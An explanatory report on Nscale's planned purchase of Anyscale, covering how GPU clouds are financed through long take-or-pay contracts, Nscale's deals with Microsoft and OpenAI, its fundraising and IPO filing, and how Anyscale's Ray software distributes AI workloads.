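# Nscale's agreement to buy Anyscale and its move from renting GPUs to a full-stack AI cloud

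## What a GPU cloud sells and how it is paid

Nscale is a young London company that builds data centers and rents out the chips inside them for AI. On 30 July 2026 it agreed to buy Anyscale, a San Francisco company whose founders developed Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work across many machines. Nscale did not disclose the terms. Bloomberg put the price at $1.65 billion, according to the technology news site The Stack.

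GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips on which developers train and run most AI models. A GPU cloud, which the trade press also calls a "neocloud", is a company whose main business is renting them out. Nscale, Nebius and CoreWeave are all GPU clouds. CoreWeave, which is based in New Jersey, has traded on the Nasdaq since March 2025 and has to publish its accounts, so outsiders can see most of its business. All three compete with the hyperscalers, the very large general clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but several hyperscalers are also CoreWeave's customers.

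Nscale wants to become what it calls a "full-stack AI cloud", meaning one supplier for the power, the buildings, the GPUs and the software. The phrase also appears in the shareholder letter in CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. This section goes up the stack from the bottom to show what Anyscale adds.

### The layers of an AI cloud

The lowest layer is electricity. GPU clouds give their size in megawatts because a site adding chips usually runs out of power long before it runs out of floor space. CoreWeave ended 2025 with a little over 850 megawatts in use and contracts for about 3,100. Power also takes a long time to arrange, so CoreWeave expects to sign long-term supply contracts for a new site before it has any customer for it.

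The next layer is the data center, a building full of electrical and cooling equipment. Recent GPUs are packed so closely and run so hot that operators cool them with liquid instead of relying on air. CoreWeave leases most of its 43 data centers and has only begun to build its own, so it depends on its landlords. In November 2025, it announced delays at sites that an outside developer was preparing. Owning more of this layer is part of Nscale's pitch to investors.

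The GPUs go into servers, and fast cables join the servers into a cluster, a group of machines that works as one system. Training a large model splits the work over thousands of chips that keep exchanging intermediate results, so a slow link leaves expensive chips idle. CoreWeave runs only Nvidia GPUs because its customers' contracts specify Nvidia chips.

A cluster needs software to manage it. Kubernetes is an open-source system that starts packaged programs on a cluster's machines, monitors the programs, and restarts any that stop. Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing, holds jobs in a queue and gives each one a block of machines when enough are free. CoreWeave sells a managed version of Kubernetes and a product that runs Slurm on top of it, along with monitoring tools that detect failing machines before they delay a job.

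Neither system has much information about what happens inside a job. The software layer, which includes Ray, has to split a training run, a large collection of documents or a stream of user requests into pieces, send them to different machines, collect the results, and keep going if a machine fails partway through.

The top layer of the stack is finished services, which customers use without managing GPUs themselves. A customer's program sends text to a model through an interface and gets an answer back, and the customer pays for each token (a word or fragment of a word) that the model processes. Nscale has sold at both ends of the stack. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, some Nscale customers pay for dedicated GPU servers or whole clusters, and others pay by the token.

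What a customer buys depends mostly on whether it already has engineers. An AI laboratory with its own systems team may want only chips and cables, perhaps with Kubernetes on them, and would find anyone else's software a hindrance. A hospital that wants to fine-tune a model (adapt an existing one) on its own scans, or a retailer that wants to run a forecast for every product in every shop, is unlikely to employ people who can keep a job running across hundreds of GPUs. These customers either need the software layer too or skip the lower layers and pay per answer.

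The Stack argues that most companies are like the hospital, and that GPU clouds will have to sell more than chips to outlive the AI boom. It may be right about the number of companies, but they don't yet account for most of the spending. CoreWeave's biggest customer by far in 2025 was Microsoft, which needs little help running a cluster.

### Reserved and on-demand sale

A GPU cloud sells all this in two basic ways, by reservation and on demand. In a reservation, one customer commits to a fixed amount of capacity for several years, normally on "take-or-pay" terms, which means it owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. On-demand customers rent by the hour and leave when they like. CoreWeave offers both, but most of its revenue comes from reservations, and its committed contracts averaged about five years in length at the end of 2025.

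Suppose a GPU costs its owner $2 an hour over its working life, whether or not anyone is using it. If a customer reserves it for five years at $2.50 an hour, the owner makes 50 cents for every hour of those five years. If the owner instead charges an on-demand price of $4 an hour, they have to rent it out half the time to break even and five-eighths of the time to make as much as they would from the reservation. The owner also probably won't be able to keep charging $4, because newer chips keep arriving and lowering the price of old ones.

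A customer who reserves GPUs gets a lower price and takes over the risk that the machines sit idle. The provider still risks delivering late or having a customer who can't pay in year four, and it gives up the gain if rental prices rise.

A five-year contract protects a GPU cloud against having idle chips in year five, and nobody knows what the market will look like then. That risk looks remote during a shortage. *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites 'sold out' capacity* (Gerut, 2026) quotes Intrator in August 2026 calling near-term capacity "effectively sold out".

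The split between large reserved customers and small on-demand ones is not exact, either. Constellation Research's *CoreWeave tops $5 billion in revenue for 2025* reports Intrator as saying that ordinary companies also sign for four to five years, on terms that suit a corporate buyer.

### Borrowing against contracts

The choice between the two matters because GPU clouds buy their chips largely with borrowed money. They usually use a delayed draw term loan, in which a lender commits a sum and the borrower draws it in stages as equipment arrives. The lender takes as security both the equipment and the payments that customers have promised under signed contracts. The borrower then repays the loan from those payments, ideally with money left over.

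Often the borrower is a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that exists only to hold one project, so that the lender has a clear claim on that project's assets. Nscale (2026) announced a $1.4 billion loan in February 2026, secured by GPUs, for clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK. A later loan of up to $1.85 billion, for a campus in Texas, went through an SPV named Nscale Ward County Borrower SPV, LLC.

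GPUs lose value quickly, so a lender who seized and resold three-year-old ones might not get much for them. The customer's promised payments are the more valuable part of the loan's security, but their value depends on how likely the customer is to pay. CoreWeave cites its customers' credit quality as one reason it can borrow more cheaply. It says it cut its average cost of debt by more than three percentage points in 2025, saving roughly $700 million a year.

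Interest can be a large expense for a GPU cloud. CoreWeave had an operating loss of only $46 million on revenue of $5.1 billion in 2025, but it also paid $1.2 billion in net interest, which accounts for nearly all of its $1.2 billion net loss.

A two-year-old company with small revenue and no profits can borrow little on its own credit, but it can borrow enough to fill a campus if it has a five-year take-or-pay contract with one of the richest companies in the world. A thousand small customers paying by the hour might bring in the same revenue, but they haven't committed to keep buying, so a lender has much less assurance of being repaid. This pushes young GPU clouds towards a few very large customers, even if they might prefer a different mix in the long run.

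### Contract value, backlog and revenue

Long contracts also make a GPU cloud's size hard to state, because three quite different numbers can describe it. In another invented example, a customer signs a six-year contract worth $600 million, and service starts 18 months later, when the building is ready.

| Time since signing | Contract value | Backlog | Revenue so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of signing | $600 million | $600 million | nothing |
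| 18 months (service starts) | $600 million | $600 million | nothing |
| 2½ years | $600 million | $500 million | $100 million |
| 7½ years (contract ends) | $600 million | nothing | $600 million |

Contract value is the total that the customer may pay over the life of the deal. It counts in full as soon as both sides sign, which can be years before anyone switches on a chip. The Next Web's *Nscale wants a $51bn US IPO* makes this point about Nscale's own headline figure. Revenue is what the company has earned by delivering the service, so the $600 million contract has produced none on the day it is signed.

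Backlog is the part of signed contracts that a company has not yet delivered. US accounting rules define a strict measure of it, called "remaining performance obligations", and companies often publish a looser one as well. CoreWeave's "revenue backlog" adds other amounts that the company expects to count as revenue in the future (Gerut, 2025). At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had $60.7 billion on the strict measure and $66.8 billion on the looser one, compared with revenue of $5.1 billion that year.

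The table assumes that everything goes to plan. If the building is a year late, all the revenue comes a year late, but interest still accrues on money already drawn. Some contracts also depend on conditions, such as construction milestones or the availability of capacity, and The Energy Mag's *Nvidia-Backed Nscale Touts $103 Billion Contract Book Ahead of IPO* notes that Nscale had not publicly disclosed how much of its total depended on such conditions. A large contract value is good evidence of demand but weaker evidence that the money will arrive, and it gives very little idea of when.

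### The prospectus and customer concentration

A private company can publicize whichever of the three numbers it prefers. But before selling shares to the public in the United States, it must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator, unless an exemption applies, and it typically does so on Form S-1, as the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains. The main part of that filing is the prospectus, which every buyer must receive. According to the SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024), the prospectus must describe the company's business, finances, results, management and risks, and include audited accounts.

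The list of risks tends to be long because a company protects itself by including every risk its lawyers can think of. In CoreWeave's annual report, the list takes up nearly fifty pages. The figures are usually more informative than the risks.

*Nscale Filing Puts $103.4 Billion in Active and Contracted TCV* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Nscale's prospectus divides total contract value into "active" and "active and contracted". By the November 2026 version, the active and contracted total was $105.8 billion, of which about $6.4 billion was active, and Nscale expected revenue of $307.5 million for the first nine months of the year (Dina, 2026, *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt*). CoreWeave, which measures contracts slightly differently, had a similar backlog of $104 billion in August but took in far more money, $2.58 billion in a single quarter.

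Investors also check a prospectus for customer concentration, the share of revenue or contract value that comes from the largest customers. CoreWeave's March 2025 filing to go public showed that one customer had supplied more than half of its $1.9 billion in revenue (Garfinkle, 2025, *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO*). The dependence then grew, with Microsoft alone accounting for about 67% of revenue in 2025.

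Measured by backlog, CoreWeave looked much less dependent on a single customer. No customer made up more than 35% of backlog at the end of 2025, down from 85% at the start of the year, after OpenAI and Meta signed large contracts. Unlike the revenue figure, which describes past sales, the backlog figure depends on CoreWeave building the capacity and the new customers paying for it.

Relying on one large customer may not worry a lender when that customer is Microsoft and the contract is take-or-pay. One very solvent customer is arguably safer than fifty start-ups, and the loan should be repaid by the time the contract ends. Shareholders are more exposed because their returns also depend on what happens after that. The customer can build its own data centers or go to a rival, and if it renews, it can press hard on price because the provider has no other customer of that size. CoreWeave warns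 that its main customers may develop services that compete with its own.

The remedy is to find more customers. On CoreWeave's earnings call, Intrator promoted contracts with ordinary companies, which Constellation Research calls critical to diversification. Like the hospital, many ordinary companies will not sign GPU contracts unless someone also supplies the software to run the GPUs.

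## 2024 to mid-2026: Nscale grows on a few large contracts

Nscale relied on Microsoft even more than CoreWeave did, and it was a far smaller company. Its revenue rose from $19.1 million in 2024 to $33.0 million in 2025, according to Rijo's *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (2026), which draws on the prospectus. Microsoft supplied about 73% of the 2025 revenue, according to *1034亿美元合同，微软(MSFT.US)和Anthropic合计占85%* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. All other customers together paid Nscale roughly $9 million that year, while it spent $45.6 million on the direct costs of its service, excluding equipment depreciation.

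By the end of that year, Nscale had also promised Microsoft nearly 200,000 GPUs, which it would have to pay for largely with outside financing.

### A spin-out from a crypto miner

Josh Payne, Nscale's founder and chief executive, worked in coal mining and then cryptocurrency mining before he turned to AI. He and Nathan Townsend founded Arkon Energy, which The Next Web describes as a Melbourne crypto miner. Crypto miners earn digital coins by running specialized computers around the clock, so they do best where electricity is cheap. An AI data center needs the same basic power and buildings, but its chips cost far more and need much better cooling and cabling.

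In December 2023, before Nscale existed, Payne announced that Arkon had raised $110 million, partly to triple its American capacity and partly to prepare an AI cloud service at its Norwegian site, according to Computer Weekly's *Nscale explained*. Two months later, Arkon started talks to merge with a shell company in Amsterdam, which would have given it a stock-market listing without a normal share sale. The two sides abandoned the merger in November 2024. In the meantime, Nscale had split off from Arkon. It was incorporated in the UK on 29 May 2024.

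The new company had one working data center, a 60-megawatt site at Glomfjord in Norway that used to belong to Arkon. Coinlive, a crypto news site, reports that Nscale's early GPU cloud ran mainly on chips from AMD, Nvidia's chief rival, but also used several Nvidia models. Nscale had separated from Arkon, but Rijo reports that a reorganization in May 2026 put both businesses under one parent company, Nscale Limited.

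In July 2024, less than two months after it was legally formed, Nscale bought Kontena, which made modular data centers that can be installed quickly, including in remote places. Nscale's announcement of the purchase already called the company "a fully vertically integrated AI cloud platform", meaning that it owned every layer from the building to the software. In the same announcement, Payne called the purchase "an important step towards our goal of vertical integration". Payne's description fits better, because Nscale had one data center and a pipeline of undeveloped American sites, and most of the integration remained to be done.

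Nscale raised money slowly at first. Computer Weekly reports a seed round of about $30 million in December 2023, before Nscale was a separate company, and a $155 million Series A (the first large sale of shares to private investors) a year later. By then Nscale counted 1,300 megawatts of possible sites in Europe and North America, but it planned to develop only 120 megawatts of that in 2025.

In January 2025 Nscale said it would spend $2.5 billion on British data centers over three years and had bought its first UK site, at Loughton in Essex. The government called the company, which had not yet had to file any accounts, "one of our leading home-grown success stories". Computer Weekly questions that description because most of Nscale's directors lived abroad, most of its equipment was in Norway and its parent company was Australian.

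### The contracts of 2025

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, gave Nscale its first famous project. In July 2025 the two companies and Aker, a Norwegian industrial investor, announced Stargate Norway, named after OpenAI's data center program. The data center would be near Narvik, north of the Arctic Circle, where hydropower is plentiful and cheap. Nscale would design and build it, and a joint venture owned equally by Nscale and Aker would own the site. The companies planned 230 megawatts of capacity, possibly rising to 520 later, and 100,000 Nvidia GPUs by the end of 2026.

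OpenAI committed to very little. Its announcement, *Introducing Stargate Norway*, said that OpenAI "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", meaning a customer that agrees to buy what a plant produces. No lender would have accepted that statement as security for a loan. But two months later, Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) called OpenAI the Narvik plan's "anchor customer", and many readers must have assumed that a contract existed.

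In September 2025 Microsoft signed a $6.2 billion agreement with the joint venture for about 52,000 GPUs at Narvik. Microsoft and Nscale also planned to build what they called the UK's largest AI supercomputer, at Loughton. The same month, OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced a separate project, Stargate UK. In October Microsoft added sites in Texas and Portugal. The table is based on Nscale's October 2025 announcement.

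| Site | Nvidia GB300 GPUs for Microsoft | Planned start | Who held the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 104,000 | third quarter of 2026 | Ionic Digital, which leased it to Nscale |
| Narvik, Norway | 52,000 | not given | Nscale and Aker |
| Loughton, UK | 23,000 | first quarter of 2027 | Nscale |
| Sines, Portugal | 12,600 | first quarter of 2026 | Start Campus |

These add up to 191,600, which Nscale rounded to "approximately 200,000". About 75,000 of them, at Narvik and Loughton, were already in the September plans, so the new business in October was about 117,000. All of it was on other companies' sites, although Nscale advertised vertical integration. Loughton had also slipped slightly from Nscale's original target of going live by late 2026.

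Nscale originally stated in the announcement that Microsoft had an option on another 700 megawatts in Texas from late 2027. In November 2026, Nscale withdrew that sentence as incorrect.

By a crude estimate, Microsoft's 191,600 GPUs would cost more than $20 billion to set up. In March 2026 The Information put the price of setting up one gigawatt of Nvidia servers at more than $50 billion. Nscale's Texas plan fits 104,000 GPUs into about 240 megawatts, or 2.3 kilowatts each, and at that rate Microsoft's GPUs would draw about 440 megawatts. Even if the estimate is off by half, the cost was hundreds of times Nscale's annual revenue.

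### Paying for the GPUs

Nscale raised money seven times between December 2024 and July 2026, counting only the larger announced deals.

| Date | Type | Amount | Main investors or lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Series A shares | $155 million | Sandton Capital Partners |
| September 2025 | Series B shares | $1.1 billion | Aker |
| October 2025 | Advance on Series C | $433 million | Blue Owl, Dell, Nvidia, Nokia |
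| February 2026 | Loan secured on GPUs | $1.4 billion | PIMCO, Blue Owl, LuminArx |
| March 2026 | Series C shares | $2 billion, including the $433 million | Aker, 8090 Industries |
| May 2026 | Loan for Narvik | $790 million | ABN AMRO, DNB, Eksfin, Nordea |
| July 2026 | Revolving credit | $900 million | twelve banks |

Nscale raised about $3.3 billion by selling shares, and lenders committed about $3.1 billion. The total was less than a third of the estimated cost of Microsoft's first 191,600 GPUs. Such a gap is normal because a GPU cloud borrows as each site nears opening, but it meant that Nscale had to keep lenders willing to fund it for years.

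Aker led the Series B. Bloomberg reports that Aker contributed $285 million in cash and land, including the ground under the Narvik site, for 9.3% of the company, which implies a valuation of about $3.1 billion. Nscale's September 2025 announcement also lists Dell, Nokia and Nvidia as investors, and all three sell equipment that Nscale needs. A supplier that invests in its customer can expect some of the money back as orders, so Nvidia's stake is weaker evidence of Nscale's value than the stake of a fund manager such as Fidelity, which also invested.

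A week later many of the same investors added $433 million through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), according to Nscale's October 2025 announcement. Investors in a SAFE pay at once and receive their shares later, normally at the next funding round. The next round was the Series C of March 2026, in which Nscale raised $2 billion at a valuation of $14.6 billion, according to its announcement (2026). That total includes the SAFE, so the new cash was a little under $1.6 billion.

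Nscale's valuation had risen almost fivefold in less than six months, although its revenue had barely begun to grow. The main changes were in its order book and in lenders' readiness to finance it. The February loan, for example, was for what Nscale described as GPU clusters "for customers with executed contracts", with some money left over for clusters it hoped to find customers for later.

Nscale was also preparing to list on the stock market. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that it planned to do so in the second half of 2026. On 3 February 2026 Wang and Vinn reported for Reuters, in *Nvidia-backed UK AI firm Nscale hires banks for IPO, sources say*, that the company had hired Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan to prepare the listing. Their sources were unnamed and all three companies declined to comment, but Rijo found in the SEC's records that Nscale submitted a confidential draft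 of its prospectus two weeks later. In March three people well known to American investors and European governments joined the board: Sheryl Sandberg and Nick Clegg, both formerly of Meta, and Susan Decker, a former president of Yahoo.

According to The Information, papers that Goldman Sachs prepared for investors in the Series C showed forecast revenue of $1.5 billion in 2026 and $30 billion in 2027. Nscale needed almost everything to go right to meet those forecasts. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $140.6 million, so it would need nearly ten times as much in the second half to reach the 2026 forecast.

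Unlike the earlier loans, the July credit line was a revolving facility, which lets Nscale draw money, repay it and draw it again, much like an overdraft. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nscale closes a $900m revolving credit facility to fund its data-centre build-out*, points out that Nscale had until then borrowed project by project, and that twelve large banks seldom join in lending to a two-year-old company. She calls the list of banks "arguably the real signal". It is a signal, but banks often lend to a company to win work selling its shares, and at least six of the twelve, including J.P. Morgan, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, later appeared in the prospectus among the banks selling Nscale's. Nscale did not publish the interest rate, which would have been a better guide to how risky the banks thought the loan was.

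### The Monarch campus

Nscale's largest purchase by planned size before Anyscale was in electricity. On 17 March 2026 it announced an agreement to buy American Intelligence & Power Corporation (AIPCorp), which was developing the Monarch Compute Campus in Mason County, West Virginia. According to the announcement, the site covers up to 2,250 acres and would have two gigawatts of power by the first half of 2028 and about eight by 2031.

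Monarch would make its own electricity. It has state approval as a microgrid, a local power network that can run without the public one, and Nscale planned to power it with roughly 1,000 Caterpillar gas generators. These small generators are available much sooner than large gas turbines, the usual choice, which buyers wait years for. A 2025 West Virginia law also helps by putting very large data centers in state-controlled districts, which takes most of the decision away from local opponents. The Information found residents near the site who worried about noise, air pollution and light.

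At $50 billion per gigawatt, the servers alone for eight gigawatts would cost $400 billion. No company of Nscale's size could plan to spend that much, so eight gigawatts is what the site could hold if enough customers came.

AIPCorp was seven weeks old at the time of the purchase, formed by a merger between the site's original developer, Fidelis New Energy, and the investment firm 8090 Industries. 8090 had also led Nscale's Series C with Aker, which was announced eight days before the purchase. Because 8090 had an interest on both sides of the sale, Nscale's other shareholders had good reason to check the price, though this doesn't mean the price was wrong.

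Microsoft was again the prospective tenant at Monarch, signing a letter of intent for 1.35 gigawatts starting in late 2027. The Next Web's *Nscale signs 1.35GW Microsoft LOI for a West Virginia AI campus* (2026) gives the size as around 430,000 GPUs, more than twice the October order. *Microsoft's Monarch Option*, from the newsletter measuredai, describes the letter as non-binding, which made it closer to OpenAI's statements about Norway than to a take-or-pay contract. In August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, signed for capacity at Monarch rather than Microsoft.

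### OpenAI drops out of Norway

On 9 April 2026 OpenAI said it was pausing Stargate UK because of British regulation and energy prices. That project also depended on renting GPUs from Nscale. Five days later Nscale announced that Microsoft would take more than 30,000 additional GPUs at Narvik in 2027, using Nvidia's Rubin chips, the generation after the GB300. Nscale did not mention OpenAI or Stargate in the announcement.

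Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been in talks for capacity at Narvik but never reached an agreement. Quartz (2026) cites a source who told CNBC that OpenAI had wanted to lease about half of the site.

OpenAI disputed that it had left. Its spokesperson told ITPro (*Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*) that the company was "moving ahead with our plans in Norway" and would use the computers there through Microsoft. OpenAI also confirmed to CNBC that renting this way would cost it less, according to Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap*. Keegan's *OpenAI pulls out of Stargate Norway, hands data center off to Microsoft* counts Norway as OpenAI's third retreat from a Stargate site, after Britain and a planned expansion in Abilene, Texas.

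These accounts can all be true. OpenAI may well run its models on the chips at Narvik, but it will pay Microsoft for them, and Microsoft will pay Nscale. That is better for Nscale's lenders, because Microsoft is among the safest debtors in the world, while OpenAI was spending far more than it earned.

Microsoft appears to have taken nearly all the capacity OpenAI had wanted at Narvik. At the Texas rate of 2.3 kilowatts per GPU, Microsoft's first 52,000 chips there need about 120 megawatts. Rubin chips need more power, about 3.1 kilowatts each if the plans for Monarch are a guide, so another 30,000 would use some 95 megawatts. Together they would use about 215 of the campus's 230 megawatts, leaving very little for anyone else.

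Nscale quickly filled the gap with Microsoft, an existing customer that had money and needed chips while GPUs were scarce. The site's cheap power was as useful to Microsoft as to OpenAI. Less than four weeks after the announcement, Nscale had its $790 million loan for Narvik and the possibility of borrowing as much again for a 115-megawatt expansion, according to The Next Web's *Nscale secures $790m financing for Narvik AI data centre* (2026). The banks probably would not have lent so quickly if half the campus had been empty.

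Nscale probably lost some time, though, because the first plan had 100,000 GPUs running by the end of 2026 and Microsoft's additional chips are due in 2027. Nscale had also just taken on more of the risk by agreeing with Aker in March to fold the joint venture into Nscale. According to ITPro, this made Aker Nscale's largest shareholder. Without Microsoft, Nscale alone would have had to deal with the empty half.

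Losing OpenAI as a second large customer had a more lasting effect. With OpenAI as a direct tenant, Nscale could have made it and Microsoft compete for capacity at Narvik when contracts came up for renewal. Instead Microsoft became the only large tenant there and then ordered more capacity elsewhere. On 5 May Nscale (2026) announced that it would supply Microsoft with over 66,000 Rubin GPUs at Sines from late 2027, and would itself spend €695 million on a second building and shared equipment. In three weeks Microsoft had added about 96,000 GPUs to its orders, about half the October total.

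Google would rent the capacity in Britain that OpenAI had given up, according to a Bloomberg report cited by ITPro. That might have diversified Nscale's customers somewhat, but Google is another hyperscaler, so Nscale would still have been selling to a handful of companies that all build their own data centers.

The quick re-letting in April 2026 is also weak evidence of what would happen in a slack market, because Microsoft was short of capacity that spring. If Microsoft ever has too much, Nscale will need another tenant for several campuses at once, and a few hundred small customers cannot rent 200 megawatts in a week.

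### The software Nscale already had

Nscale also had products for smaller customers. In April 2025 it opened a serverless inference service, its first offering available without a private contract. Customers pay by the token and don't manage the machines. Daniel Bathurst, then chief product officer, told Enterprise AI World that the private cloud was still the best choice for large corporate work, and that fine-tuning and dedicated endpoints (a model on GPUs reserved for one customer) would follow. In September, when it announced the Series B, Nscale promised a fine-tuning service, an "AI Studio" and better orchestration tools, which place jobs on machines and keep them running.

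By mid-2026 Nscale sold most of this under the name Nscale Cloud. Customers with their own engineers could rent dedicated GPU nodes and reserve machines that sit close together on the fastest Nvidia links. On top of these, Nscale offered managed Kubernetes and a managed Slurm that runs on Kubernetes, according to its *Production-grade orchestration for AI*. CoreWeave offered two very similar services. Customers who wanted none of these could use the inference service, fine-tune a model, or test prompts in a workbench. The inference interface follows OpenAI's format, so developers who already use OpenAI's models can switch without rewriting much of their code.

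The range was respectable for a company of that age, but parts of it were unfinished. In early 2026, the menu of Nscale's documentation listed tools for evaluating models as "coming soon". Large GPU clusters were available only through the private cloud, and customers had to contact Nscale to get one. Nscale offered smaller clusters on demand, but later dropped them and removed the interface that customers' programs used to control them. *Clusters*, Nscale's guide to the service, now opens with a warning about the removal and directs readers to individual machines. Any customer who had written scripts for the old service would have had to rewrite them. Young cloud companies often withdraw products like this, which is one reason cautious firms prefer Amazon.

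The bigger gap was in the middle of the stack, in software that divides a job across many GPUs. Kubernetes and Slurm don't do this, so customers still have to write their jobs to run that way, and Nscale's early-2026 products included nothing to help. A hospital could send questions to a standard model on Nscale's service or fine-tune one from the catalog. If it wanted to clean ten million scans, train its own model on them and then run the result every night, its engineers had to bring their own software for dividing the work or install and maintain an open-source system on Nscale's Kubernetes.

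Microsoft needed none of this, because it has its own software and wanted chips, power and a building. Nscale's engineers therefore had two different jobs, building software and providing data centre capacity, and nearly all the contracted money depended on the second. Customers other than Microsoft brought in about $9 million in 2025, including all token sales and small rentals. Some of that may have come from other large reserved deals, so the self-service products probably earned less than $9 million.

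### How new was the full-stack plan?

Nscale's full-stack strategy predates the Anyscale deal by about two years. In July 2024, when it had one data center, the company called itself "fully vertically integrated". In March 2026 it announced the AIPCorp deal as the creation of a "Full Stack AI Hyperscaler". Its June 2026 home page, *The engine of superintelligence*, offers "a complete AI cloud platform". When it closed the credit line on 7 July, three weeks before it agreed to buy Anyscale, Nscale (2026) described itself as "a full-stack AI cloud platform".

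Nscale spent more narrowly, buying companies that helped it build more capacity for customers who wanted a lot of it. Kontena made data center modules, and AIPCorp brought land and power. Future-tech, which Nscale bought before February 2026, is a European consultancy that engineers data centers. Nscale developed its software in-house but gave it less attention than its projects in Texas and Narvik.

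Nscale had been promising software since 2024. In July 2026 it agreed to buy Anyscale, its first large purchase up the stack and towards customers who need help. Bloomberg reported a price of $1.65 billion, slightly more than all the new cash in Nscale's Series C.

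## 2016 to 2025: Ray, the software that spreads AI work over many machines

Anyscale's founders started Ray about three years before founding the company. In 2016 Robert Nishihara and Philipp Moritz were graduate students at the University of California, Berkeley, where Ion Stoica, the third founder, was a professor. The students' AI experiments needed far more computing power than one machine could supply. Nishihara, Moritz and Stoica (2025) recall in *Ray is Joining The PyTorch Foundation* that they spent most of their time building infrastructure to run the experiments.

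The students worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Suppose a simulated robot is learning to walk. One part of the program simulates thousands of attempts, mostly on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in every computer. A second part picks the robot's next movement, and a third uses the results to improve the robot's behavior, often on GPUs. The three parts constantly exchange data. Some attempts end in milliseconds because the robot falls over, and others last minutes.

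Each available tool handled some of this. The Berkeley group first tried to build on Apache Spark, a popular system for processing large datasets that earlier students in the same lab had written. Spark works in stages, and every machine has to finish one stage before any can start the next. If 99 simulations take one second and the hundredth takes a minute, 99 machines sit idle for 59 seconds. *Ray* (Moritz, Nishihara and colleagues, 2017) gives two more reasons for abandoning Spark: it added too much delay to each small piece of work, and it had no good way to keep a simulator or a model running between steps.

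The delay mattered because each piece of work was so short. Moritz and colleagues considered a cluster of 200 machines, each with 32 processor cores, running pieces that last five milliseconds. Each core finishes 200 pieces a second, so the cluster needs 1.28 million new pieces every second. Spark and similar systems took tens of milliseconds to assign a single piece, longer than the piece would take to run.

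### How Ray runs a program

A hospital that wants to clean ten million scans and run a model on them faces a simpler version of the same problem. Its engineers might start with a Python function that opens one scan, removes the patient's name and corrects the brightness. If they add one line above the function, Ray can run each call to it as a "task" on any machine in the cluster.

A Python program normally waits for a function to finish before moving on. Calling a Ray task instead immediately returns a "future", a placeholder for a result that doesn't exist yet. The program can therefore start thousands of tasks in a loop and collect the results later. It can also pass a future to another function, which Ray starts when the first result is ready. If some tasks take much longer than others, the program can ask for whichever results arrive first.

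A task keeps nothing in memory after it ends. If the hospital's model takes a minute to load onto a GPU and has to be reloaded for every scan, ten million scans would need 19 years of GPU time for loading alone. Ray avoids this with "actors". The engineers write a Python class, which bundles data with the functions that use it, and Ray starts it as a process that stays on one machine and keeps its data between calls. The model loads once, and the hospital then sends it one batch of scans after another.

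Ray can send each new task to whichever machine is free, but an actor stays on the machine where it started, so a busy actor can become a bottleneck. Actors are also harder to restore after a crash, because the contents of an actor's memory depend on everything it has done so far.

Ray puts the results of tasks in an object store, memory on each machine that all the programs there can read. Functions pass each other short labels for the data, called references, so a large scan doesn't have to travel through the main program between tasks. If the next task runs on the same machine, it reads the scan directly from the shared memory. If it runs elsewhere, Ray copies the scan to that machine first. Programs can't change an object once it is in the store, so its copies always match. When the memory fills up, Ray moves the least recently used objects to disk.

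The engineers also state what each piece of work needs, perhaps one CPU for cleaning a scan and one GPU for the model. In the original design, every machine has its own scheduler, which tries to run new tasks on that machine. If the machine is overloaded or has no GPU, its scheduler passes the task to a global scheduler, which picks the suitable machine with the shortest expected wait. That wait is the time in the queue plus the time to copy the data over.

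Suppose machine A already holds a task's data but has 20 tasks waiting, each of which takes a tenth of a second, so the new task would wait two seconds. Machine B has only two such tasks waiting, but copying the one gigabyte of data to it takes a second, which makes the wait 1.2 seconds. The task goes to B. If the data were five times as large, the wait at B would be 5.2 seconds and the task would go to A.

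When a machine fails, the results in its memory are lost. Ray keeps a record, called the lineage, of which function produced each result and from which inputs. It uses this record to rerun the necessary tasks on other machines, going back several steps if the inputs are lost too. This only works if a function gives the same result every time and has no other effects. For example, rerunning a function that emails a patient might send the email twice.

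### The original measurements

Moritz and colleagues tested Ray on Amazon's cloud. It ran a million tasks a second on 60 machines and more than 1.8 million on 100, exceeding the target of 1.28 million. It completed 100 million tasks in 54 seconds. The tasks were empty, so the test measured how fast Ray could hand out work, and real programs would run far fewer tasks a second.

To test recovery, they ran chains of short tasks in which each task needed the result of an earlier one, and removed machines during the run. Ray recomputed the missing results, and each surviving machine kept working at about the same rate. When they added machines back, the cluster returned to its original speed. In a second test, they killed two of ten machines, which held 400 of the cluster's 2,000 actors. Ray rebuilt the 400 actors on the other machines in about 70 seconds. Because the actors had saved their state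 at intervals, Ray had to repeat 500 calls instead of 10,000.

Ray also did well on the problem its developers wrote it to solve. On a standard test with a simulated humanoid, a Ray program running on 8,192 processor cores reached the target score in a median of 3.7 minutes, against ten minutes for the best published result. The specialized system used for comparison could not finish with 2,048 cores. For a different learning method, Ray's developers cut the cost by a factor of 4.5 by moving simulations from GPU machines to cheaper CPU ones. They estimated that the saving would reach a factor of 18 if the customer also used "spot" machines, which cloud providers can take back at any time, assuming these cost a quarter of the normal price.

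All these tests are old, and Ray's authors ran them, but they explain why Ray spread beyond reinforcement learning. Programs that mix short and long jobs, some on CPUs and some on GPUs, turned out to be common in AI.

### The libraries

Few engineers at a hospital would want to write everything out of tasks and actors, so Ray comes with libraries for common jobs.

| Library | What it does | A hospital's use for it |
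|---|---|---|
| Ray Data | Moves large datasets through CPUs and GPUs | Clean ten million scans and run a model on them |
| Ray Train | Runs one training program on many GPUs | Train a new model on the cleaned scans |
| Ray Serve | Keeps models running and sends them requests | Check each new scan as it arrives |
| RLlib | Reinforcement learning | Learn to schedule the scanners, using a simulation |

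Another library, Ray Tune, trains many versions of a model with different settings to find the best.

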